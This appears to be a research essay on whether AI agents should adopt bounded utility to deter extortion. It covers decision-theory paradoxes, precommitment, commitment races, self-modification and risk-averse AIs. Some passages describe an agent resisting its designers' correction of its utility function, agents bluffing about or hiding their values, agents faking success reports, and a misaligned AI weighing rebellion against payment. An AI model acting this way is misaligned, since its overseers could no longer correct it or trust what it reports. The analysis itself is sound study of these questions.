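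An agent might avoid this result by rejecting one of its assumptions. De Blanc thought the assumption about perceptions was perhaps the most questionable, because it resembles assuming that people care about perceiving their friends and not about the friends themselves. But an unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, sketches a similar argument without that assumption. The agent values every happy life equally, treats the universe as a program, and halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. For each number m, one program reproduces everything the agent has observed and then runs a happy life f(m) times, where f grows enormously fast. Specifying m takes about log m bits, so the program's probability falls only in proportion to 1/m, and the sum of f(m)/m diverges.

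Different beliefs can make expected utility converge even when utility is unbounded. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post in favour of bounded utility, imagines a universe that has exactly n planets with probability 2^−n, each worth 1. Utility has no upper limit, but expected utility is 2, and capping utility at 20 would lower that by only about two millionths. An agent whose beliefs about threats were equally thin-tailed would also gain almost nothing from a distant floor on its utility. The post's author replied that this requires a very strange prior, one that penalizes large numbers. That description is fair, because simple programs can produce enormous numbers, and the agent would have to treat those programs as far less likely than their simplicity suggests.

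An agent may have no best option even when every option has finite expected utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a utility function for which an agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better to wait one more step. An agent choosing where to cap its utility could face the same problem if each higher cap sacrificed less value, as measured by U, and deterred threats almost as well.

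### The case for a bound without threats

Unbounded values also conflict with principles that many decision theorists accept, which is a reason for bounds even if nobody ever makes a threat. The standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility. However, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that utility must be bounded if expected utility is also to rank every lottery with infinitely many outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms are more demanding. According to Goodsell, one of them requires a prospect's value to lie between the values of its possible outcomes, and the St. Petersburg lottery violates this because it is better than all of its outcomes.

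Russell and Isaacs show how an agent can lose money this way. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers to swap it for another St. Petersburg ticket, based on different coin tosses, and to add $100. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. She refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, because the payout was certain to be finite.

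Lin can still lose money even if she foresees the offer. In another version, she knows that the stranger will tell her what her ticket has paid and then offer to swap it for the undecided one for $100. She also knows that she would accept after hearing any result. Before she hears it, she would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than swap and lose $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, though she could have heard the result and kept her ticket for free.

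Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to a question, it should be at least as good overall, whether the list of answers is finite or countably infinite. Savage's principle covers only finite lists, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting it apply equally to infinite ones.

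Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a contradiction without any sequence of trades. Suppose a lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, a prize worth 1 with probability 1/4, a prize worth 3 with probability 1/8, one worth 9 with probability 1/16 and so on. Now replace every result, including nothing, with a half chance of the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement (a half chance of 3 is better than 1), so the whole lottery should be better. But the probabilities are the same as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

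An agent whose values are unbounded in both directions has a worse problem. Suppose a lottery has prizes of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair has a negative expected value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first prize and every pair have positive expected value, so the lottery seems better than nothing. To avoid this contradiction, the agent must give up the principle that if every gamble in a mixture is worse than some outcome, the mixture is no better than that outcome.

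These arguments alone don't require a bound small enough to deter a threatener. A limit of −10^30 would satisfy them and still give a threatener enormous leverage. Russell and Isaacs add that bounded utility is enough to avoid Lin's losses but isn't necessary. Their character Maggie regards a trip to the aquarium as infinitely better than a trip to the park, and her preferences meet their conditions. Yet she would give up any chance of the park to avoid the slightest reduction in her chance of the aquarium, which makes her an ideal target for extortion.

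### Precommitment in place of a bound

An agent may be able to avoid the losses without changing its values. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss an endless series of bets devised by the philosopher Vann McGee. Someone will toss a coin until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if tails comes on the first toss. The second loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss and wins $9 if it first comes on the second. The third loses $10 if tails first comes on the second toss and wins $21 if it first comes on the third, and so on. Each bet is favourable on its own, but anyone who takes them all loses exactly $1, no matter which toss first lands tails.

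Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an agent choosing all its bets at once should judge them as a set, and can take a finite number of them. If the bets come one after another, an agent that can bind itself does the same by committing in advance to stop. An agent that can't bind itself may be ruined, but they attribute this to its inability to commit, not to irrationality. They conclude that a rational agent's utility can be unbounded.

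Michael St. Jules makes a similar suggestion in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, comparing the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he expects to be paid in town. Once in town, the traveller would rather keep the money, but a driver who foresees that will leave him behind. Most people conclude that the traveller should be able to commit to paying, not that he should value money differently. Similarly, Lin could commit to swapping tickets whatever she learned on the doorstep, and she would end up with an equally good ticket and $50 more.

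St. Jules offered this as a possible defence but still preferred bounds, because he found such commitments "messy, risky and ad hoc". He also doubted that the defence works in every case. The defence does not seem to answer Christiano, whose contradictions arise within a single ranking of lotteries, before any later choice. Russell and Isaacs object that an agent which picks one strategy at the start and sticks to it has, in effect, stopped using decision theory for everything else. That objection seems too strong, since the agent can use any decision theory to choose its strategy and needs to bind itself only where it expects its preferences to reverse.

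St. Jules at first described Savage's axioms as fairly weak. A commenter objected that they require consistent preferences over every mathematically possible pairing of states with outcomes, including physically impossible ones, and called this an extremely strong assumption. St. Jules agreed and struck out that description, but added that "physically impossible" usually means very improbable rather than certainly false, since current physics could be wrong. He thought an agent might reasonably ignore St. Petersburg lotteries, but that a principled reason to ignore them would be hard to find. The case for a bound therefore depends less on the authority of the axioms than on how seriously an agent should take lotteries it will almost certainly never face.

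### The case for keeping unbounded values

Defenders of unbounded values can point to how a cap would affect an agent's concern for others. Goodsell develops an argument of McGee's about an agent that places an upper limit on the value of happy lives. Let n be a number of happy lives whose value is already very close to the limit. The agent chooses between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin.

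| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One person lives happily and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born, and all but n die painlessly as babies |
| No chocolate | One person lives happily without the bar | All 100n people live happily |

If n is large enough, the agent must prefer the first gamble, because the bar adds more to its utility than the other 99n lives do. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. A defender of bounds could set the limit so high that the case would never arise in practice, but a higher limit gives less protection against threats.

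In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Methuselah is choosing only for his own life. For any probability above zero, there is some number of extra years that he would rather have at that probability than a dollar for certain. His preferences seem coherent, yet only an unbounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs also find them reasonable, and admit that they don't know how to reconcile this with their own argument. Goodsell constructs a decision theory for unbounded utility and proves it consistent, though it has to do without the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The charge of incoherence therefore depends on whether principles that work for finite lists of outcomes must also hold for infinite ones, which is not obvious.

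Another defence, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post, is that "the utility function is not up for grabs". If an agent cares about every additional life, the mathematical difficulties this causes don't show that it should care less. Christiano says that rejecting unbounded utility is the easiest way out of his paradoxes, but doubts that we are free to reject a preference.

This matters for what such an agent would do rather than what it should do. Under U, coherence has no value of its own, and only the size of losses like Lin's matters. If a commitment prevents those losses, an agent that judges by U will prefer it to a cap, because the commitment gives up no large gains. If the agent's expected utilities diverge, it can't calculate that adopting V is better, even if V would serve it well.

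The agent's designers might still decide that it should have bounded values, as might the agent itself if it can reconsider what is worth wanting. One reader of Christiano's post reported abandoning unbounded utilities because of it. That reader had changed their mind about ethics, rather than calculating, with an unbounded utility function they still held, that adopting a bounded one would bring about better results. An agent that only maximizes U can adopt a bound only through such a calculation, which requires expected utilities it can compare and threats that outweigh everything the bound would make it neglect.

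## Whether a threatener would see, believe and respect the change

An agent that expects the benefits of a utility floor to outweigh its drawbacks is assuming that threateners will notice the floor, believe in it and lower their demands. Threateners act on their beliefs about the target's values, so a floor they wrongly believe in can deter them as effectively as a real one.

### Four combinations of floor and belief

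In a simplified version of the running example, a threatener can inflict −1,000, and it either demands 50 or makes no threat. As before, it carries out one in ten refused threats and loses 20 each time it does. A target with no floor therefore gives up the 50, while a target with a floor at −100 refuses. A threatener that expects a refusal makes no threat.

In each cell below, the first number is the target's average result judged by U, and the second is the threatener's. The figures leave out the distortion cost.

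| | Threatener believes there is a floor | Threatener believes there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Target has a floor | 0, 0 | −100, −2 |
| Target has no floor | 0, 0 | −50, 50 |

If the target has a floor and the threatener believes it, the threatener makes no threat and nobody is hurt, though the threatener misses a gain of 50. If the threatener doesn't believe it, both suffer. The threatener demands 50, the target refuses, and the target's average loss, measured by U, is 100, twice what it would have given up without the floor. The change of values therefore leaves the target 50 better off if the threatener can see it and 50 worse off if not.

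If a threatener doesn't believe the change, an agent with a surrogate goal suffers less than one with a utility floor, because a floor changes how the agent responds to threats against its original goals. According to Baumann, an agent with a surrogate goal still cares about its original goals and still responds to threats against them, so it ends up no worse off than before.

An agent that has no floor but seems to have one does best, since it escapes the threat and still guards against extreme harms. An agent that openly has no floor pays the 50. Bluffing hurts the threatener, and it also hurts agents with real floors, which will find it harder to convince anyone once a bluff is discovered.

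A threatener may make the threat even if it thinks the target probably has a floor. It gains 50 if the target pays and loses only 2 on average if the target refuses, so it will make the threat unless it is more than 96% sure that the target has a floor. If it can also demand 10, which a target would pay with or without a floor, it will switch to the smaller demand once it is about 77% sure that the target has one.

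### Preferences chosen for their effect on others

Economists have studied the same question for people and firms. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, trace back to Schelling the idea that a player can gain by pursuing something other than its own payoff. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need to trust one another, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. A blush helps only because others can see it and few people can fake it. In Frank's model, people have the tastes that best bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive. Refusing to pay 50 when the alternative is a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 is an action of that kind.

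The most general result comes from Heifetz and colleagues. In their model, each player maximizes its true payoff plus a distortion, whose strength can be positive, negative or zero. They prove that for almost every combination of payoffs and distortions, some nonzero strength raises a player's true payoff if the other player can see the distortion and has none of its own.

One of their examples shows why. Each player picks a number and earns (a − b × the other's number − its own number) × its own number. With a = 100 and b = 0.5, two undistorted players both pick 40 and earn 1,600. Suppose one of them acts as if a were 101.

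| | Distorted player picks | Other player picks | Distorted player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Hidden distortion | 40.5 | 40 | 1,599.75 |
| Visible distortion | 40.53 | 39.87 | 1,602.4 |

Deviating from 40 barely lowers the player's payoff, because 40 was its best choice and the payoff is nearly flat around a best choice. The other player's reaction raises that payoff by about ten times as much. If the distortion is hidden, the other player doesn't react, and the player only takes the small loss.

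This theorem does not prove that a floor would benefit the target. It does not establish which direction of distortion helps, and in the example a player who visibly acts as if a were 99 earns only 1,597.1. The proof also requires choices that can vary by small amounts, but a target facing a demand of 50 can only pay or refuse. A floor at −900 would not change the target's choice, because it would still concede up to 90. Only a floor above −500 would make it refuse. Heifetz and colleagues accept that their method does not cover games with a finite number of choices, and that such games have to be examined as a whole, as in the table of four cases.

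They also apply the theorem to a player who hires a delegate with different preferences, which is the position of Armstrong's designers.

The rest of this literature is about which preferences would survive in a population where the more successful types spread. The answer depends on how well players can observe one another's preferences. If they can't observe them at all, payoff maximizers are stable, a result that Heifetz and colleagues attribute to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) among others. Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are visible, payoff maximizers are not stable in many symmetric games with finitely many choices. For example, a population of payoff maximizers who all defect is not stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding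 Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes the mechanism as a "secret handshake", by which newcomers with suitable preferences can invade any population that reaches an inefficient outcome.

Between these extremes, the quality of the information matters more than how often players get it. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can make a strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing its choice) unstable if the signal fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, adds that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict equilibrium stable, however often players receive it. This suggests that an agent with a floor may benefit more from occasional thorough inspections than from frequent rumours.

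Making values visible does not necessarily end extortion. In the small game, a successful threat moves 50 from the target to the threatener and destroys nothing, so no other outcome is better for both of them. An argument that only rules out inefficient outcomes therefore cannot rule out extortion. Threateners and targets also have different roles, which a symmetric game ignores. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the approach of Dekel and colleagues to several populations and to any degree of observability. That is a better fit, but efficiency would still not decide between the outcome where the target pays and the one where nobody threatens it.

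### Making a floor known

Baumann calls credibly broadcasting a change in values a "nontrivial problem" for an agent. With a surrogate goal, part of the difficulty is that the agent has a strong incentive to keep the new goal secret, since anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. He therefore suggests announcing the change before making it.

An agent with a floor has the opposite incentive. It does better under both U and V if everyone knows about the floor, because a threatener that knows will demand less. But an agent without a floor also benefits if others believe it has one, so an announcement from either is weak evidence.

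How an agent behaves when it isn't under threat is better evidence, but an agent can fake that too. In the running example, an agent with a floor at −100 skips certain precautions and so loses 0.9 a year, as measured by U. An agent without a floor could skip the same precautions to look as if it had one. If that convinced threateners, its yearly loss to threats would fall from 5 to 0.5, which is much more than the 0.9 it would give up. The two agents would then behave differently only if a threatener tested them with a threat anyway.

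AI systems may be able to show a threatener that their values have changed in ways that people can't. Baumann suggests that a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target to see how it responds. Designers could also build the new values in from the start, so the agent would have no old values that a sceptic could suspect it of keeping. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that other agents can in theory read an AI agent's code, or run it on test inputs if they can't see inside it. It adds that mutual code reading has yet to find practical applications.

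Language models can already predict how some programs will behave by reading their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

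The researchers also had agents write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of rewriting. They told some agents to deceive their opponents when that would help, including through how their code looked. Those agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on inspection. However, each agent saw only its opponent's code from the previous round, so a threatener in that position would learn what the target's values used to be.

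Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how common floors are. Suppose a threatener reads a target's code with that accuracy, whether or not the target has a floor, and concludes that it has one. If half of all targets have floors, the threatener can be 88% sure, enough for it to cut its demand from 50 to 10. If only one target in ten has a floor, it can be 45% sure and should keep demanding 50. The first agents to adopt floors would therefore get the least protection from them, because floors would still be rare.

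Today's models probably read code better than those of 2025, but the programs in this test were short scripts. An AI system whose values lie in the weights of a neural network has no line of code that sets its floor. How much an outsider can see also depends on how designers make the change. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal through written instructions, further training, and ordinary code that splits the task into several separate queries. An outsider could read the instructions and the code, but not what the training had done to the weights. Even after reading them, the outsider would have to trust the model's judgement at each step.

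Transparency is therefore a matter of degree, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models it that way. Each program in the model receives a set of probabilities over the programs its opponent might have submitted. With full transparency, these probabilities identify the opponent's program exactly. With no transparency, they are the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and changing the program doesn't influence the opponent. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. That result may not hold for extortion, where a threatener can use transparency to prove that it will carry out its threat.

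### Punishment for adopting a floor

A threatener that sees and believes the change may still resent it. Baumann calls a change of values "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats against the agent less attractive. Such a change gives threateners a reason to punish agents that adopt it, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would target the agent's original values, because the agent still cares about those while deciding whether to change. A floor on utility is threatener-hostile, and so is a commitment never to give in. A surrogate goal need not be, since the threatener can extract as much as before. Oesterheld and colleagues count this among its advantages.

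A floor can't protect an agent from threats against adopting it, because the agent still judges that decision by U. Suppose a threatener announces that it will inflict −1,000 on any agent that installs a floor, and the agent puts the chance of this at 0.1. The expected punishment is then 100. In the running example, a floor at −100 saves the agent 3.6 a year after distortion, so the agent would need to keep it for about 28 years to make up for the expected punishment.

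But this punishment is itself a threat, so the threatener needs a reason to make it and some commitment to carry it out. Once the floor is in place, the threatener would lose 20 by punishing the agent and would not regain the concessions it has lost. A threatener with only one target therefore has no reason to follow through, and the target has good reason to doubt that it will. A threatener with many targets is more worrying, because it loses 4.5 a year for each one that adopts a floor. If punishing one agent kept just one other from following, the threatener would recover its 20 in less than five years.

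Baumann says that this is not a decisive argument against hostile changes. An agent can weaken it by adopting its floor before any threatener can object, as an AI system would if its designers built the floor in. He also suggests introducing a surrogate goal first, so that any later punishment targets that goal. But the agent can't hide the floor from punishers while showing it to everyone else who might threaten it, since they may be the same agents.

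### Threats already made and races to commit

Adopting a floor after the threat can make matters worse. Suppose the threatener demands 80 under threat of −1,000, and has already set up a device that will automatically carry out half of all refused threats. An agent that acts on U gives in, because refusing would mean an expected loss of 500. If the agent now adopts a floor at −100, the expected loss from refusing is only 50 by its adopted values, so it refuses. The threatener can no longer respond to the change, so the agent has exchanged a loss of 80 for an expected loss of 500, measured by U.

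A threatener might try to put every target in this position by committing to base its demands on the values the target held at some earlier date, however the target has changed itself since. Against such a threatener, a new floor only moves the target from giving up 50 to losing 100 on average, so a target that knows of the policy in advance does better, as measured by U, to leave its values alone. But the threatener also loses something under this policy whenever it meets a target with a floor, so each side would prefer that the other adapt.

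Better information does not settle which side adapts to the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious winner. The threatener may give up because the target is sure to refuse, but it is just as plausible that the target gives in because the threatener is sure to carry out the threat. If only one side can predict the other, the advantage may go to the side that can't. The threatener may see the target's floor and be influenced by it, while a target that can't see the threatener's vow to ignore floors can't be influenced by that vow.

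In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls agents that choose only by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any threat that is credible enough, unless they care sufficiently about their reputation. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control the other, so agents that understand this have a reason to hurry. "First" refers to what an agent knows when it commits, rather than to clock time. An agent yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own, so an agent that commits before learning anything about the other has nothing to yield to.

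Such races go wrong in two ways. Agents may commit without knowing what the others have done, and lock in demands that can't both be met. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either sees the other's commitment. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not help, because the other side could exploit the promise by demanding more.

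The agenda counts changes of values as commitments, and a floor can produce the same kind of clash. If the target adopts its floor at the same moment as the threatener sets up its device, the target refuses the demand, which neither side would have wanted. The threatener would have demanded at most 50 if it had seen the floor first, and the target would have kept its old values and paid 80 if it had seen the device first.

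The other danger is that an agent commits before it has thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet many years later, they end up at war. He thinks that agents would balance the urge to commit against the value of learning more, but that the race to commit first would push them to do so sooner than is good for them collectively. Haste in adopting a floor does a more ordinary kind of harm, because it leaves the agent little time to estimate the small probabilities on which the floor's value depends.

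Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, and a floor is probably a fairly mild commitment to make in one. An agent that adopts a floor demands nothing of others and doesn't have to harm anyone. The floor leads to conflict only when the other side has committed to a threat, so two agents that both adopt floors have nothing to fight about.

### Threateners that never make contact

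Some writers on decision theory consider threats between agents that can't communicate, perhaps because they are too far apart. The threatener predicts how its target will behave, and does something the target dislikes unless it predicts a concession. The target has to work out that such a threatener exists and what it wants. Kokotajlo thinks the race to commit is especially intense here, because many others may in effect be observing an agent's thoughts and acting on them, so the agent can't bluff and is under pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

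How much a floor protects the target then depends on what the threatener bases its prediction on. If the threatener can simulate the target in detail, it will find the floor and know for certain whether the floor is real. If it can't, it has to reason from more general facts, such as what kind of designers tend to build such agents, what those designers value and how often they install floors.

A threatener might also deliberately ignore details about its target. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents may prefer to base their demands on coarse facts about the other side, because responding to fine details invites others to manipulate them. A threatener that treats all agents of a certain type alike will not change its demand just because one of them has a floor. By the earlier figures, more than about 77% of those agents would need floors before the threatener did better by demanding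 10 instead of 50. Until then, agents with floors refuse and do worse, as measured by U, than agents without them.

An agent in this position can't protect itself by changing alone. It can expect some protection if agents like it reason as it does, because its own decision to adopt a floor is then evidence that most of them will too. Even then, the floor would definitely distort the agent's decisions, and it would be adopted to influence threateners that the agent has never observed and that may not exist.

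## Whether an agent that starts with bounded utility keeps it

Suppose an agent's utility has had a floor and a cap from the start, perhaps because its designers built them in, and the agent can now rewrite itself. It judges any change by its current values, so it has a reason to keep its bounds, at least while nobody else reacts to them. How strong that reason is depends on how the agent evaluates its own future.

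### Goal preservation as a theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation into a theorem and found agents for which it fails. At each step in their model, an agent takes an action in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future, so a unit of utility t steps away counts as γ^t, where γ is below 1.

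The model has three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate a plan.

| Agent | Judges a future step by | Expects to act then on | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current or its future policy | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

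Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, one command sets the agent's utility function to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the command because it will then rate every position as perfect. An ignorant agent assumes that changing its utility function won't change how it plays, so it has no reason to use the command or avoid it. A realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, and because it currently wants to win, it doesn't use the command. Similarly, a hedonistic agent would discard a lower bound on its utility along with the rest of its values, and an ignorant agent could lose the bound by accident.

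By the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to also chooses actions that are optimal by its first utility function. To prove this step by step, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, so an optimal agent won't choose it. This holds for every percept, including threats that the agent thinks very unlikely.

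In the running example, an agent with a floor at −100 refuses to pay 50 under a threat of −1,000, because by its own values refusing means an average loss of only 10. It therefore expects a successor with no floor, which would pay, to do 40 worse each time it is threatened, or 2 a year if the yearly chance of a threat is 0.05. The successor would be right to pay as judged by U, but the agent uses its own bounded utility to decide whether to keep the floor.

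The theorem protects the agent's behaviour, not its code. A realistic agent may rewrite itself to run faster, or replace its utility function with another that leads to the same actions. It may also let its successor choose differently when every option leads to an outcome below the floor, because it is indifferent among those outcomes. This hardly affects deterrence, which depends on how the agent compares a small concession with a great harm. The successor may also have poor plans for situations that could arise only from actions the agent will never take.

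Total utility in this model is already bounded between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Any agent with a floor and a cap on each step's utility fits this range after rescaling. The proof shows that the agent will keep acting on whatever utility function it started with, and the bounds and the discounting only ensure that the expected values exist. The theorem therefore can't show that bounded values last longer than unbounded ones.

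The model also assumes that neither the agent's percepts nor the utility of what happens depends on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable if the agent's internal workings are private, but it excludes a threatener that inspects the agent's values and adjusts its demands. The model also doesn't cover outsiders who rewrite the agent, or an agent that tampers with its own evidence. For example, a realistic chess player would keep its wish to win but might alter the chess program to report victories.

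In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong stated the general result more loosely, calling it "almost a theorem" that expected utility maximizers are stable under self-modification as long as, among other things, no other agent cares about their internal structure or presses them to change. He thought the opposite result was somewhat stronger: an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is under pressure to become one that does, because it can lose resources for no gain. An agent with bounded utility is not under that pressure, since it already maximizes expected utility.

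Stability has a drawback for designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its utility function. If the designers set the floor at −10 and later decide that −100 would have been better, the agent has the same reason to resist their change as anyone else's.

### Satisficers and bounded maximizers

In another post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that an agent content with a certain level of expected utility can easily reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. This argument doesn't show that an agent with a cap would remove it. Such an agent also seems to be content at a certain level, but the argument doesn't apply to it.

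Armstrong argues that expected U is at least as high with a maximizer of U in charge as with a satisficer, because a maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes takes another. If a satisficer finds planning hard and rewriting itself easy, it can meet its target by becoming a maximizer and leaving the planning to its new self. A commenter objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, and Armstrong replied that it has no reason to refrain either.

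Another commenter described a satisficer that has to change. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, because they meet her target.

| Sally plays as | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips |
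|---|---|---|---|
| A satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| A maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

She expects to reach her target only if she becomes a maximizer, so she rewrites herself before the toss. Now suppose that Sally instead maximizes a bounded utility function, where each paperclip up to the ninth is worth 1 and any more are worth nothing. Then 9 paperclips are as good as 10. Her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she becomes an unbounded maximizer, so she has no reason to change.

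If x is the number of paperclips and E[x] is its expected value, the satisficer in effect tries to raise min(E[x], 9), while the bounded maximizer tries to raise E[min(x, 9)]. The satisficer averages the outcomes and then applies the limit, while the bounded maximizer limits the value of each outcome before averaging. A commenter showed how much these can differ with the example of a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The average is 10 paperclips, so the satisficer is content with the gamble, although it will almost certainly get nothing. The bounded maximizer values the gamble at 9 × 10^−100 and would much rather make 9 paperclips.

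The same distinction matters for threats. In the running example, a floor of −100 on each outcome limits the agent's concession to 10. If the agent applies the floor only to the average, a 0.1 chance of −1,000 counts as −100, as it would with no floor, and the agent will concede up to 100. It does even worse against a 0.1 chance of −10,000, because refusing averages −1,000 and conceding 500 averages −500, but both count as −100, so the agent has no preference between them.

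Armstrong explained the difference more generally in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. A satisficer applies a step function to expected utility, counting anything below the target as 0 and anything at or above it as 1. An option with higher expected utility never scores lower on this scale, which is why satisficers can become maximizers but not the reverse. But an agent can instead apply a function f, such as a floor and a cap, to the utility of each outcome. If it then maximizes E[f(U)], it is simply a maximizer of f(U).

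Other limits on expected utility can have stranger effects. Armstrong considered an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6. It has three options worth 0, 5 and 10, but someone will remove one at random before it chooses. If it ranks the options consistently, its expected utility always falls outside the range. It can get an expected utility of 5 with a circular ranking, preferring 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0. Armstrong described this design as highly unstable and likely to turn itself into something else quickly.

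The argument about satisficers is partly about what the word means. In the comments, Armstrong agreed that an agent with the limit built into its utility function is already a maximizer. The game-show example also depends on Sally making each choice as it comes. An updateless satisficer, which chooses its whole strategy in advance, would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips without having to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this to mean that updateless satisficers would often behave like maximizers. One commenter thought they would stay closer to ordinary satisficers, because they could still choose any strategy that met the target.

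### A capped function that resists arguments against risk aversion

A bounded agent's choices can look foolish, and reflection might lead it to change them. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, defend one type of capped utility function against this worry. They want developers to train AI systems to place less and less value on additional resources. A system with bad goals would then prefer a likely small payment for cooperating to a less likely chance of seizing everything. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

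u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the system's wealth and a sets how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows, so the function has a cap.

In their main example, a is 0.01 per dollar. A system that rebels has a 50% chance of gaining an enormous fortune and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. However large the fortune is, its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5. Cooperating is better if

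0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20, and an offer of $394 is enough. If the system put the chance of payment at 60%, about $180 would be enough. Without a cap, some prize would always be large enough to make it rebel, as Thornley and MacAskill note.

Thornley and MacAskill concede that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe looks unwise, but they argue that the usual reasons for abandoning a preference don't apply. The system maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and isn't vulnerable to the usual money pumps, in which an agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. If its probabilities are coherent, it also isn't vulnerable to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

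Two further arguments could lead many risk-averse agents to accept bets they would otherwise refuse. According to the long-run argument, an agent that turns down a risky bet once should accept it if it will face the same bet many times, because the luck will even out. The many-copies argument applies the same reasoning to many copies of an agent, each facing the bet once. If the copies all care about their combined payoff, they may agree to all take the bet.

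Both arguments fail for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion when the bets are independent. In an example from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a = 0.01 considers a coin toss for $100 as good as a guaranteed $38, so it would rather have a guaranteed $40. For independent bets, the expected value of e^(−aw) is the product of one factor per bet, so the guaranteed amounts the agent considers as good as each bet add up. A hundred tosses are worth about $3,800 to the agent, so it would turn them down for a guaranteed $4,000, even though they would pay more than that about 97% of the time.

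A cap alone does not produce this result. Suppose the agent has the softer cap from the earlier discussion, V = 100U / (100 + U), where U is the number of dollars won. A certain $40 has a utility of about 28.6 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 25, so the agent declines a single toss. But a certain $4,000 has a utility of about 97.6 and a hundred tosses have an expected utility of about 98.0, so it accepts the hundred.

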